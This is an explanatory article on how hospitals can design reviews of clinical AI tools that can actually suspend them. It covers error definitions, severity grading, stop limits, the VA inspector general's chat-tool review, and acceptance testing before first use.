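# Quality assurance for clinical AI tools: designing reviews that can stop a tool from being used

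## What reviewing a clinical AI tool involves, and when the review is only nominal

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning to produce output used in patient care, such as a risk score, a reading of a scan, a drafted note or a decision on a prescription. Reviewing one means comparing its outputs with the right answers, so far as anyone can establish them, and using that comparison to decide whether clinicians should start using the tool, keep using it or stop. Most American hospitals now have AI tools to review. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) puts the share using AI in 2025 at 81%, based on survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, though that figure includes billing and scheduling software as well as tools for care.

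Hospitals, health agencies and vendors commonly say that they review clinical AI tools. Some of these reviews are nominal, meaning that they could not stop a tool from being used whatever the reviewers found. Either nobody had decided what would count as a failure, or the people who saw the failures had no power over the tool.

### The tools and the people around them

Risk scores have been in hospitals longest. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes, and a score above the cut-off the hospital sets triggers an alert. About 70% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used AI to predict inpatients' risks.

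Image readers, used at 55% of hospitals, analyse scans. A typical output is a mark around a suspected tumour on a mammogram. Scribes, the most common use at 73%, record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the note for the medical record, which the clinician is supposed to correct and sign. Chat assistants are less specialised and produce whatever the user asks for. For example, a doctor might paste in a month of chart entries and get a one-paragraph summary. About a third of hospitals also offered a chatbot to patients.

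The remaining systems act with little supervision, and their output is itself an action, such as renewing a prescription without a clinician's prior approval. There is little evidence on how many hospitals use them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* describes a November 2025 survey in which health system leaders called unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes care, but a vendor, Carta Healthcare, released the survey, which covered attitudes more than practice.

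A tool's vendor is the company that makes or sells it, and its deployer is the hospital, clinic or agency that puts it into use. The vendor is often the company that already supplies the hospital's records system. Among hospitals with predictive AI, Richwine and colleagues found that 74% had models from their records supplier, 68% from some other company and 55% from their own staff. For generative AI, which produces new text or images, other companies were the most common source, at 85%. Richwine and colleagues suspect that most "self-developed" tools are commercial models that a hospital has modified, for instance by writing its own instructions for them. A hospital that does this has changed the product, so the vendor's test results no longer quite describe what its clinicians are using.

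The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software only if it counts as a medical device, and some predictive models in hospitals do not, as MedTech Dive noted in its coverage of an earlier hospital survey. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for AI in June 2026, but *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) describes it as voluntary. For many tools, then, only the deployer can find out how the tool performs on its own patients.

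### What clearance and accuracy figures leave open

FDA clearance establishes less about a tool than a hospital might suppose. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to a product already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to show that the device helps patients or, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out, test it prospectively on people. The older product may have been cleared through the same route on equally slight evidence, so, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. Radiology accounts for 78% of those 1,357 devices.

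*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. Manufacturers reported a randomised trial for six of them and an assessment of bias for 60, or 8.7%. They gave a sample size for fewer than half of the devices, and the median of those reported was 300. Manufacturers may have shown the FDA more than they published, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device has only the published information.

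A vendor's own accuracy figure has a different weakness, which is that it describes how the tool performed at other hospitals. The usual measure for a risk score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where results ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

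Vendors' figures are sometimes accurate. For Epic's deterioration index, which flags inpatients who are getting worse, Patel and colleagues found 0.79, close to the company's 0.80. But a buyer cannot tell from the brochure whether a figure is accurate.

An accurate figure would not be enough either. In 2022 Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, about as good as or better than Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. Although all four systems had tuned the model beforehand, the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's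 cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60%, because a higher cut-off flags fewer patients. At the cut-offs that caught 60%, one in four flagged patients had sepsis at Emory but only about one in eight at Michigan, so Michigan's staff would have to assess about twice as many flagged patients for each one with sepsis.

The AUROC also depends on which patients are included in the calculation. Epic advises users to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back. Wong and colleagues followed that advice, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the analysis, so the AUROC does not reflect how the model performs for those patients.

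AI tools that read medical images raise the same problem. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that radiology departments test a product on representative local data before use, adjust its threshold if necessary, and keep monitoring it after installation.

### How many hospitals test their tools

In a 2025 *Health Affairs* article, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. According to the University of Minnesota's summary of the article, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others.

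Newer data look better, though a careless comparison makes them look better than they are. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used the 2024 round of the same survey. They report that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after putting it into use. Those shares include hospitals that had evaluated only a few of their models. The fairer comparison with Nong and colleagues is with hospitals that evaluated all or most of them:

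| Evaluated all or most predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |
| After putting them into use | no data | 58% |

In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital.

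Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found in the same 2024 data that 47% of hospitals did all three checks on most or all of their models, while 33% did none of the three at that level. Hospitals with all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely than those with just one to be early users of generative AI, as opposed to planning to use it the following year. This is an association, and they offer hospitals' caution as one possible explanation, but it suggests that the hospitals best equipped to test the new tools were not the quickest to install them.

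These figures have two important limits. First, they cover only predictive models, and the published results of the 2025 survey, in which scribes overtook risk prediction, include no figures on evaluation. Second, they rely on hospitals' own reports that they "evaluated" models. Chang and colleagues do not report how many evaluations led a hospital to withdraw a model, or who could have ordered a withdrawal. They do report that 74% of hospitals held more than one body accountable for evaluation, and a quarter held four accountable. They liken this to the layered controls that banks use, but it could equally mean that each body expects another to act.

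### Six conditions for a review that can stop a tool

Testing a tool does nothing for patients unless a bad result leads somewhere. For that, a review has to meet six conditions.

1. The reviewers define errors before they count any, including which ones are serious, in the sense that they could plausibly harm a patient if nobody caught them. If the definition comes afterwards, people with a stake in the tool can argue each error away.
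2. They check enough outputs to find the errors. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in one note out of a hundred: someone who reads twenty notes will, about four times in five, see none.
3. They are free to report what they find. An employee of the vendor may not be, and nor may a junior doctor whose head of department chose the product.
4. A limit, fixed in advance, obliges someone to act once the errors pass it.
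5. Someone can switch the tool off, with the authority to do it and the technical means.
6. Ignoring the result costs somebody something, whether that is money, a contract or a post.

Doing one part of a review well does not make up for doing another part badly. If a hospital carefully checks thousands of notes but sends the results to a committee that cannot suspend the AI scribe, the review is still nominal.

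There is near agreement on parts of this list. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises institutions to specify before deployment which failures are unacceptable, and to remain able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the nonprofit ECRI, urged buyers in November 2026 to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI was then still looking for hospitals to help it develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use.

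### Chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national hospital system, the Veterans Health Administration. Its staff may use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians can copy the output into a patient's record. In October 2025 the department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), began a national review of the use of these tools.

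VA OIG released *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum, on January 15, before its inspectors had finished their work. The inspectors' main concern was that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The acting director of the National AI Institute (a team of three) and the department's chief AI officer were driving the work through an informal collaboration. Neither had coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they gave clinicians the chat tools, although department policy makes that centre one of the two offices that oversee patient safety programmes.

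The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on June 11. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and minutes, interviewed leaders, and examined 135 prompts (instructions to a chat tool) that staff had shared through an internal application. They judged 79 to be clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes. The department did not centrally evaluate such prompts or their outputs, and nobody could say how widely clinicians used the tools for care.

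The inspectors did not measure the tools' error rate, and they reported no case of a patient coming to harm. They cited an outside study of AI-written clinical text, which found fabricated content at a rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. VA had no means of learning whether its own rate was better or worse. The inspectors searched the department's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is not reassuring, because the form had no category for recording AI as a cause. The patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025 but had received no formal decision. VA also had no way to identify afterwards which records staff had written with the help of a chat tool.

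The department was already handling another product differently. It was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes from recorded visits, and had classed it as "high-impact", a federal category that requires safeguards, including testing before deployment and continued monitoring. VA did not put the chat tools in that category, even though most of the clinical prompts were also requests for draft notes. It did apply the category to more than half of the uses in its 2025 AI inventory, 215 of 367, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*.

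VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and held that responsibility lay with the user. After the January memorandum, an official told Nextgov that staff always make the decisions about care. One leader told the inspectors that guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and the White House budget office had indeed told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool composes new text. Users also see only their own notes. A careful doctor may catch an error in hers, but if the same prompt drops the same allergy from charts in forty hospitals, no individual user can see the pattern.

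On paper, VA had a large incident system, a procedure for high-impact AI, and a 2023 bulletin that called for guardrails. But none of these gave anyone a way to learn that the chat tools were failing or a duty to act if they were. The inspector general could not impose that duty, because the office makes recommendations and does not run the tools. It made three recommendations, none of which was to suspend either tool. Copilot Chat had no web search when the inspectors examined it, but had gained it by the time the report appeared.

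They asked the Under Secretary for Health, who leads the hospital system, to define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permitted and who oversees them, to evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools, and to bring AI risks into the existing patient safety programmes. The Under Secretary agreed with the first "in principle" and with the other two outright, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. In June 2026 the VA OIG still listed all three as open. After the January memorandum, however, VA had already given the patient safety centre a place on its AI assessment subcommittee, and the centre had begun work on an AI category for incident reports.

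The plan for 2027 commits VA to assessing the tools' performance before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, which would partly meet the first two conditions. It doesn't specify the error rate at which VA would withdraw a chat tool, or who would withdraw it. It includes penalties for staff who use the tools inappropriately, but it is not clear that an official who disregarded a bad monitoring result would face any.

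## Defining errors and setting the limits that trigger action

Before anyone can count a tool's mistakes, the reviewers have to settle four things. They need a unit, meaning the thing that they will mark right or wrong. They also need a list of error types, a scale of severity, and a reference standard, which is the answer against which they judge each output. Sensible choices differ from tool to tool:

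| Tool | Unit | Errors to count | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe | One drafted note | Invented content, omissions, wrong facts | Recording of the visit |
| Chart summary | One summary | Invented content, omissions, wrong facts | The patient's chart |
| Risk score | One hospital stay, and one alert | Missed cases, false alarms | A later diagnosis, under a fixed definition |
| Image reader | One patient's scan | Missed cases, false alarms | Biopsy, further tests or agreement among experts |

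An error rate means little without these choices. Published rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of such summaries. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### Types of error

Researchers usually call invented content a hallucination. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe used in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic. After a patient talked about their history of cancer, the draft note included "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which is not advice a cardiologist would give. The scribe also turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. That mistake is both a wrong fact and an omission, because the medicine is missing from the note. Reviewers need a rule for mistakes that fit two types, and the simplest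 is to count each one once, under the type with the worse consequence.

Omissions are harder to count than inventions. A reviewer can check whether a sentence is invented by looking for support in the source, but to find an omission she has to read or hear the whole source. A summary is also supposed to leave some things out, so it helps to list beforehand what a note must always contain if it came up, such as allergies, current medicines, new diagnoses and follow-up plans.

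Reviewers also have to decide how much a tool may infer. Suppose a patient mentions taking metformin "for my sugar" and the note records type 2 diabetes. A strict reviewer would mark the diagnosis as invented, although most doctors would have written the same. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference differs from fabrication and that studies reporting error rates of 15% to 35% typically made no allowance for inference. Under a looser rule, though, someone defending the tool can call almost anything an inference. A hospital can limit this by including a dozen worked examples in the definition before reviewers start counting errors.

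### How the unit changes the rate

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested notes that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, wrote from mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly to compare different instructions to the model. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found invented content in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%), evidently the figure the VA's inspectors cited.

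The notes averaged 29 sentences each, so that figure means there was one invented sentence for every two or three notes, not one wrong note in about seventy. The table below gives the results per note. A "major" error is one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

| | Number found | Per 100 sentences | Per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content, all | 191 | 1.47 | 42 |
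| Invented content, major | 84 | 0.65 | 19 |
| Omissions, all | 1,712 | 3.45 | 380 |
| Omissions, major | 286 | 0.58 | 64 |

One note can contain several errors, so 19 major inventions per 100 notes means that at most 19% of notes had one.

Counting errors per note instead of per sentence also changes which type looks worse. Asgari and colleagues conclude that invented content is more likely to lead to harm, because 44% of inventions were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But per note, major omissions were more than three times as common as major inventions. Major inventions look slightly more common per sentence because the doctors counted omissions against the sentences of the transcript, which was nearly four times as long as the note.

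The average also covers set-ups that no hospital would use. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts and wrote the note from that list, and those 25 notes contained 25 of the 84 major inventions. One of the two best set-ups produced one major invention and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major inventions and no major omissions. A hospital should therefore count errors only in the version it intends to run. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the starting instructions came from the company's own product.

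Bodanki and colleagues (2026) used a smaller unit in their preprint, which Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises. They evaluated IP Insights, an Epic tool that summarises inpatients' charts, in a seven-hospital health system. The tool had written 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers split the summaries into "atomic content units", in effect single facts, and built an AI system to check each one. They developed this detector on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated.

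Yesil Science's rate of 11.79% works out at about seven flagged facts per summary. It treats every flag as a fabrication, but the detector was checked against physicians on five summaries and disagreed with them on nine facts, about 3% of the total. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of all facts, the true fabrication rate would be nearer 9%. If it instead missed fabrications in 3% of them, the rate would be nearer 15%. Yesil Science also doesn't grade errors by severity, so a reviewer couldn't compare the 11.79% with a limit for serious errors.

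The rate of invented content was 11.79% for Epic's tool, about eight times the 1.47% for GPT-4. Per document, the rate was about seventeen times as high. Neither ratio is a fair comparison of the two products, because a hospital chart is a harder source to work from than a short consultation, and software counted the errors in one study and doctors in the other.

Two other results from the preprint affect the choice of unit. The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes, which Yesil Science describes as ignoring the rest. Charts contain a lot of repetition, so only a count of omissions would show whether the tool had left out anything important. The researchers also compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of them had the same meaning. A reviewer who checks a regenerated summary may therefore be reading a different text from the one the clinician saw, so the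 hospital has to save each output as it appeared on the screen.

The whole document is a better unit than the sentence for deciding whether to stop a scribe or a summariser, because a clinician signs the whole note and one wrong dose makes it dangerous however many correct sentences surround it. Error counts per sentence are still useful to engineers looking for the cause.

### Grading severity

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco, and counted how many summaries contained each type of error. Only 33% were free of errors, while 42% contained invented content, 47% left out something relevant and 10% contained an inaccuracy. But the average error scored 0.57 on a harm scale that runs to 7, and only three errors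 scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more.

To decide whether to stop the tool, a hospital with these results needs to know the share of summaries with at least one serious error. It could truthfully report that two-thirds of summaries were faulty or that the average error was almost harmless, but neither figure is a good basis for the decision. The first would lead it to stop the tool over trivial errors, and the second would barely change if the three dangerous errors became six.

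Reviewers should grade each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had helped to write, and scored each error this way from 0 to 5. If they had graded only the errors left after correction, the scores would have depended on how carefully they checked the notes as well as on the scribe's accuracy.

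A hospital also has to say which errors are serious, with examples. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on simulated medication histories and found that 46 of 2,160 data points were wrong. Nine were wrong dates of birth. Another was an allergy to prawns that the scribe recorded as no known allergies. Each adds the same amount to the 2% error rate, but the lost allergy is plainly serious. A wrong date of birth is serious if the hospital's software uses it to match notes to patients, so the reviewers should find out whether it does before they start.

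Asgari and colleagues borrowed a finer scale from medical device safety. It combines five levels of harm, from inconvenience to the death of several patients, with five levels of likelihood. The likelihood bands need careful use in a busy service. An error in fewer than 1% of notes counts as "very low", defined as a negligible or nearly negligible possibility, but an error in 0.5% of notes would affect ten notes a week in a service that writes 2,000.

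### Choosing the reference standard

For a scribe, the obvious reference is what people said in the room. Asgari and colleagues used written transcripts instead. Checking against transcripts is quicker than listening to recordings, but it misses transcription mistakes. If a transcript already contained the error *plantenzorg*, a note that repeated it would count as correct. A hospital that buys a scribe that also transcribes the speech should check notes against the audio, at least for names of medicines, doses and allergies.

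Errors are harder to define for diagnostic tools because experts may disagree about the right answer. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) suggest establishing it through agreement among several pathologists, additional laboratory tests, or what later happened to the patient. Later outcomes are the most convincing of these but can take months or years to arrive. A panel of experts is quicker, but its answer depends on who sits on it and how they settle disagreements, which the later section on reviewers discusses.

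Whichever reference reviewers choose for judging errors, it must not depend on the tool. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to record a diagnosis of sepsis, and reviewers then use recorded diagnoses as their reference, the tool will look more accurate than it is.

### When a good headline measure hides failure

A risk score can rank patients well even if most of the patients it flags don't have the condition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's model. Measured per hospital stay, its AUROC was 0.86, which the researchers call excellent, but only 14.5% of the patients it flagged at a cut-off of 25 went on to have sepsis. When the researchers counted each prediction separately, the AUROC fell to 0.62. About 4% of alerts were correct, or one true alert for every 24 false ones, and the researchers thought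 staff could probably not sustain that workload.

The share of flags that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the tool's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it flags), its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it leaves alone) and the prevalence of the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

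In a group of 10,000 hospital stays, 2% of them with sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 160 of the 200 stays with sepsis and miss 40. It would also wrongly flag 980 (10%) of the 9,800 stays without sepsis. Only 160 of its 1,140 flags would be correct, which is a PPV of 14%, so about six in seven flags would be false.

The AUROC does not show this because it compares patients who have the condition with those who don't, so it stays the same whether the condition affects one patient in two or one in fifty. Plain accuracy is worse because it favors a model that never flags anybody, which would be right 98% of the time, over this one, which is right about 90% of the time.

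Test sets can mislead in the same way, because developers often add extra cases of a rare disease to have enough to study. Yousef and colleagues warn that predictive values from such a set may not apply in routine practice. If half the patients in the example had sepsis, the same model would have a PPV of 89%. A buyer who sees a high PPV in a brochure should ask how common the condition was among the patients tested.

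For a risk score, a hospital needs one limit for missed cases and another for false alarms. If it limits only missed cases, someone can meet the limit by lowering the cut-off until the alerts overwhelm the staff. Raising the cut-off would meet a limit on false alarms alone, but the tool would then miss more patients.

Headline measures for scribes can be misleading too. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one written by a clinician and one by the scribe. The scribe's notes scored higher overall, at 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6, mainly because they were more thorough and better organised. They scored slightly lower for accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. With 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but the total score would also have hidden a real difference.

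Some vendors report how much of each draft clinicians edit, but a low figure may mean only that clinicians have stopped checking. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tool on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those that physicians had written, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's summaries.

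### Three ways to choose a limit

Once reviewers can measure a tool's error rate, someone has to decide what rate is too high. They can compare the tool with clinicians, weigh its errors against its benefits, or set an absolute ceiling.

**Current human performance.** The case for this comparison is that patients are already exposed to human error. If clinicians make a serious error in 3% of notes and a tool would reduce that to 2%, rejecting the tool leaves patients worse off. Records made without AI are often poor. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are particularly common in intensive care. When Asgari and colleagues asked clinicians to write notes from transcripts, the clinicians' notes had slightly more invented content than the model's but fewer omissions.

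A fair human error rate for comparison is hard to find. Yousef and colleagues point out that estimates of pathologists' error rates vary with the specialty, the mix of cases and the definition of disagreement. Asgari and colleagues report bringing major errors below human rates, but their human figure, one error and four omissions per note, comes from Moramarco and colleagues, who did not grade errors for harm. They are therefore comparing the model's major errors with human errors of every kind. Their best set-up still has lower rates when all errors are included, with about 0.1 inventions and 2.2 omissions per note, though different reviewers counted the model's errors and the human ones. A hospital can get a better baseline by having the same reviewers grade both the tool's notes and a sample of the hospital's older notes, using the same definitions and without knowing who or what wrote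 each one.

**Expected benefit.** A hospital may reasonably accept more errors from a tool that prevents more harm. In principle, acting on an alert is worthwhile if PPV × (the benefit of catching a case) is greater than (1 − PPV) × (the burden of a false alarm). With 24 false alerts for every true one, the benefit of catching one case of sepsis early has to outweigh the burden of 24 unnecessary assessments. It may well do so if early treatment often saves a life and an assessment takes two minutes, but it may not if the assessments take nurses away from sicker patients or the doctors already knew about the true cases.

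The objection is that the benefits are uncertain, and the people estimating them often want the tool. Benefits and harms may also fall on different people. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a Stanford pilot in which doctors used text from an AI summary in 57% of 384 discharges. Of 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, 88% had no potential for harm and 1% had moderate potential, although 25% lacked some information. Doctors reported less burnout, which mainly benefits them, while missing information could harm patients. Patients can benefit too. Stanford University (2026) quotes a doctor who found it "very helpful" that a summary had highlighted a patient's anaemia. But there is no agreed way to weigh a doctor's burnout score against a missed diagnosis.

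A hospital can set an **absolute ceiling**, a rate above which a particular harm is unacceptable, whatever the tool's benefits and however often clinicians cause the same harm. This limit is harder to dispute because it doesn't depend on a human baseline or an estimate of benefit. It also protects individual patients from harm that might otherwise be accepted because the average results are good.

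An error ceiling may also hold the tool to a stricter standard than the clinicians it assists. If doctors make a dangerous error in 1% of notes and the ceiling for the tool is 0.2%, the hospital could switch off a tool that makes the error in 0.5% of notes, and patients would then be exposed to more of these errors.

There are still good reasons for some strictness. A tool can repeat one mistake across every clinic that uses it, whereas doctors' mistakes are more varied. The NYU Langone results also suggest that clinicians may check a fluent draft less carefully than their own work, so the same error rate could do more harm in drafts than in handwritten notes. A hospital can investigate both points. If it finds that a tool's errors are scattered and that clinicians catch them, the argument for a stricter standard is much weaker.

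The three methods work best for different decisions. A hospital can use expected benefit to decide whether a tool is worth trying. The human baseline is the most defensible basis for the ordinary limit on serious errors, provided the hospital compares signed notes written with the tool to signed notes written without it. An absolute ceiling makes most sense for a short list of errors that could kill or permanently injure someone.

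### Why limits come before results

Suppose a hospital sets a limit of 2% for major fabrications but doesn't say whether that means 2% of sentences or 2% of notes. Using the results of Asgari and colleagues, the tool would pass per sentence, at 0.65%, but almost certainly fail per note, at up to 19%. Anyone who chooses the unit or the definition of a serious error after seeing the data can therefore decide whether the tool passes.

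People can make a sound decision without a fixed limit when the result is extreme. Asgari and colleagues dropped the method of extracting facts first because major inventions had risen from 4 to 25, an increase they considered too large. A rise from 4 to 7 would have been harder to judge, and enthusiasm, sunk costs and a vendor's reassurances have the most influence in such cases. Yousef and colleagues advise laboratories to specify thresholds for escalation in advance.

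If a hospital finds that its limit was unrealistic, it should record the date and reason for the change and apply the new limit only to outputs that nobody has reviewed yet.

### Warning limits, stop limits and single events

A warning limit is an error rate that triggers investigation or heavier checking while the tool stays on. A stop limit is a rate at which the hospital must suspend the tool. If a hospital has only one limit and sets it low, it will repeatedly suspend the tool because of chance variation in the sample, until staff learn to ignore the rule or someone quietly raises the limit. If it sets the limit high, it doesn't have to act until the tool has exposed many patients to its errors.

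Some events should stop a tool after a single occurrence, before anyone calculates a rate. If an AI scribe puts one patient's conversation into another patient's record, the cause may be a software fault that is still affecting other records, so waiting for a monthly figure would be reckless. The suspension can be short, lasting until someone has found the cause and shown that it is no longer operating.

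The list of events that stop a tool has to be narrow. Even a tool with an acceptable error rate will make serious errors if it is used enough, so a rule that any serious error stops the tool would soon close every large service. An event belongs on the list if it could cause severe harm and its cause will probably recur.

### A worked example: 2,000 notes a week

Consider a hospital whose scribe drafts 2,000 notes a week. The figures here are invented for illustration. The unit is one draft, saved before the clinician edits it. A draft counts as failed if it has at least one serious error, and counts once however many it has. The reference standard is the recording of the visit. The hospital judges a serious-error rate of 0.5% acceptable and 2% intolerable:

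| Serious-error rate | Failed drafts a week | Failed drafts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (acceptable) | 10 | 520 |
| 2% (intolerable) | 40 | 2,080 |

The hospital based these numbers on older notes that clinicians had written without the scribe. It found a serious error in 1% of them, which would be 20 notes in a week of 2,000. It then estimated that clinicians correct half of the serious errors in drafts before they sign. At a rate of 2%, 40 drafts a week would have serious errors and 20 would enter the record uncorrected, so patients would be no safer than before the hospital used the scribe. At 0.5%, 10 drafts a week would have serious errors and five would enter the record uncorrected.

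The stop limit depends on the estimate that clinicians correct half of the faulty notes. If they correct only a quarter, a rate of 2% puts 30 faulty notes a week into the record, and the scribe has made things worse. The hospital would then need a lower limit, so it should measure the share that clinicians correct instead of assuming it.

The definition of a "serious" error matters as much as the limit. Asgari and colleagues found two major errors, by their definition, in 25 notes even with their best set-up. That is far above 2%, though the sample is small and the model is old. In the Stanford pilot, only one summary in 100 had moderate potential for harm. A hospital that took its definition from one study and its limit from the other could reject a good scribe or approve a dangerous one.

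In the example, the warning limit is 0.5%. If there is good evidence that the rate has risen above it, the hospital must investigate and check more notes. The stop limit is 2%. Whatever the rate, the hospital also suspends the scribe at once if content from one patient's visit appears in another patient's record, or if the same serious error appears in several notes after a software update.

If the rate of serious errors is between 0.5% and 2%, the scribe stays in use while the hospital looks for the cause. The hospital cannot tell from a small sample where in that range the true rate lies. One serious error in 100 notes is an observed rate of 1%, but that result is about as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 2%.

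## Testing a tool before first use, and refusing it

The hospital in this example can test its scribe against these limits before any clinician relies on it. Refusing a tool is easiest at that stage, because clinics have not yet reorganised their work around it. Testing normally takes four steps, and in the first two the tool's output cannot affect patients.

| Step | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | What should block the next step |
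|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test on past cases | Poor accuracy on local patients, or on some groups of them | Faults in live data, effects on staff | A missed limit, or too few cases to tell |
| Silent mode on live cases | Faults in live data, recent changes in patients or equipment | Whether clinicians trust the output too much or ignore it | A missed limit, or an unexplained drop since the acceptance test |
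| Limited launch | How clinicians use the tool, and which errors they let through | Rare errors, problems at other sites | A missed limit, or clinicians correcting fewer errors than the hospital assumed |
| Full use | Rare errors, slow changes | How patients would have fared without the tool | No next step, but the stop limit still applies |

### Acceptance tests on past cases

An acceptance test is a local test that a tool must pass before its first use on patients. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, want hospitals to treat AI tools like new imaging machines, which medical physicists test on installation and at intervals afterwards.

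The test has two parts. Staff first run a set of reference cases from the vendor and check that the installed copy gives the expected results. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this check is needed. The platform runs imaging models at six Canadian sites, and the same model gave different results depending on which version of a common software library was running it. The platform's team now sends out each model with ten scans and the predictions it should make for them.

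Staff then run the tool on the hospital's own past cases, including enough from each group of patients to show whether it performs poorly for any of them. These cases must not have been used to develop the model. Mahmood and colleagues cite a tool that the Argentine province of Salta deployed in 2017 to predict teenage pregnancies. Its accuracy looked better than it was because the developers had trained and tested it on nearly identical data.

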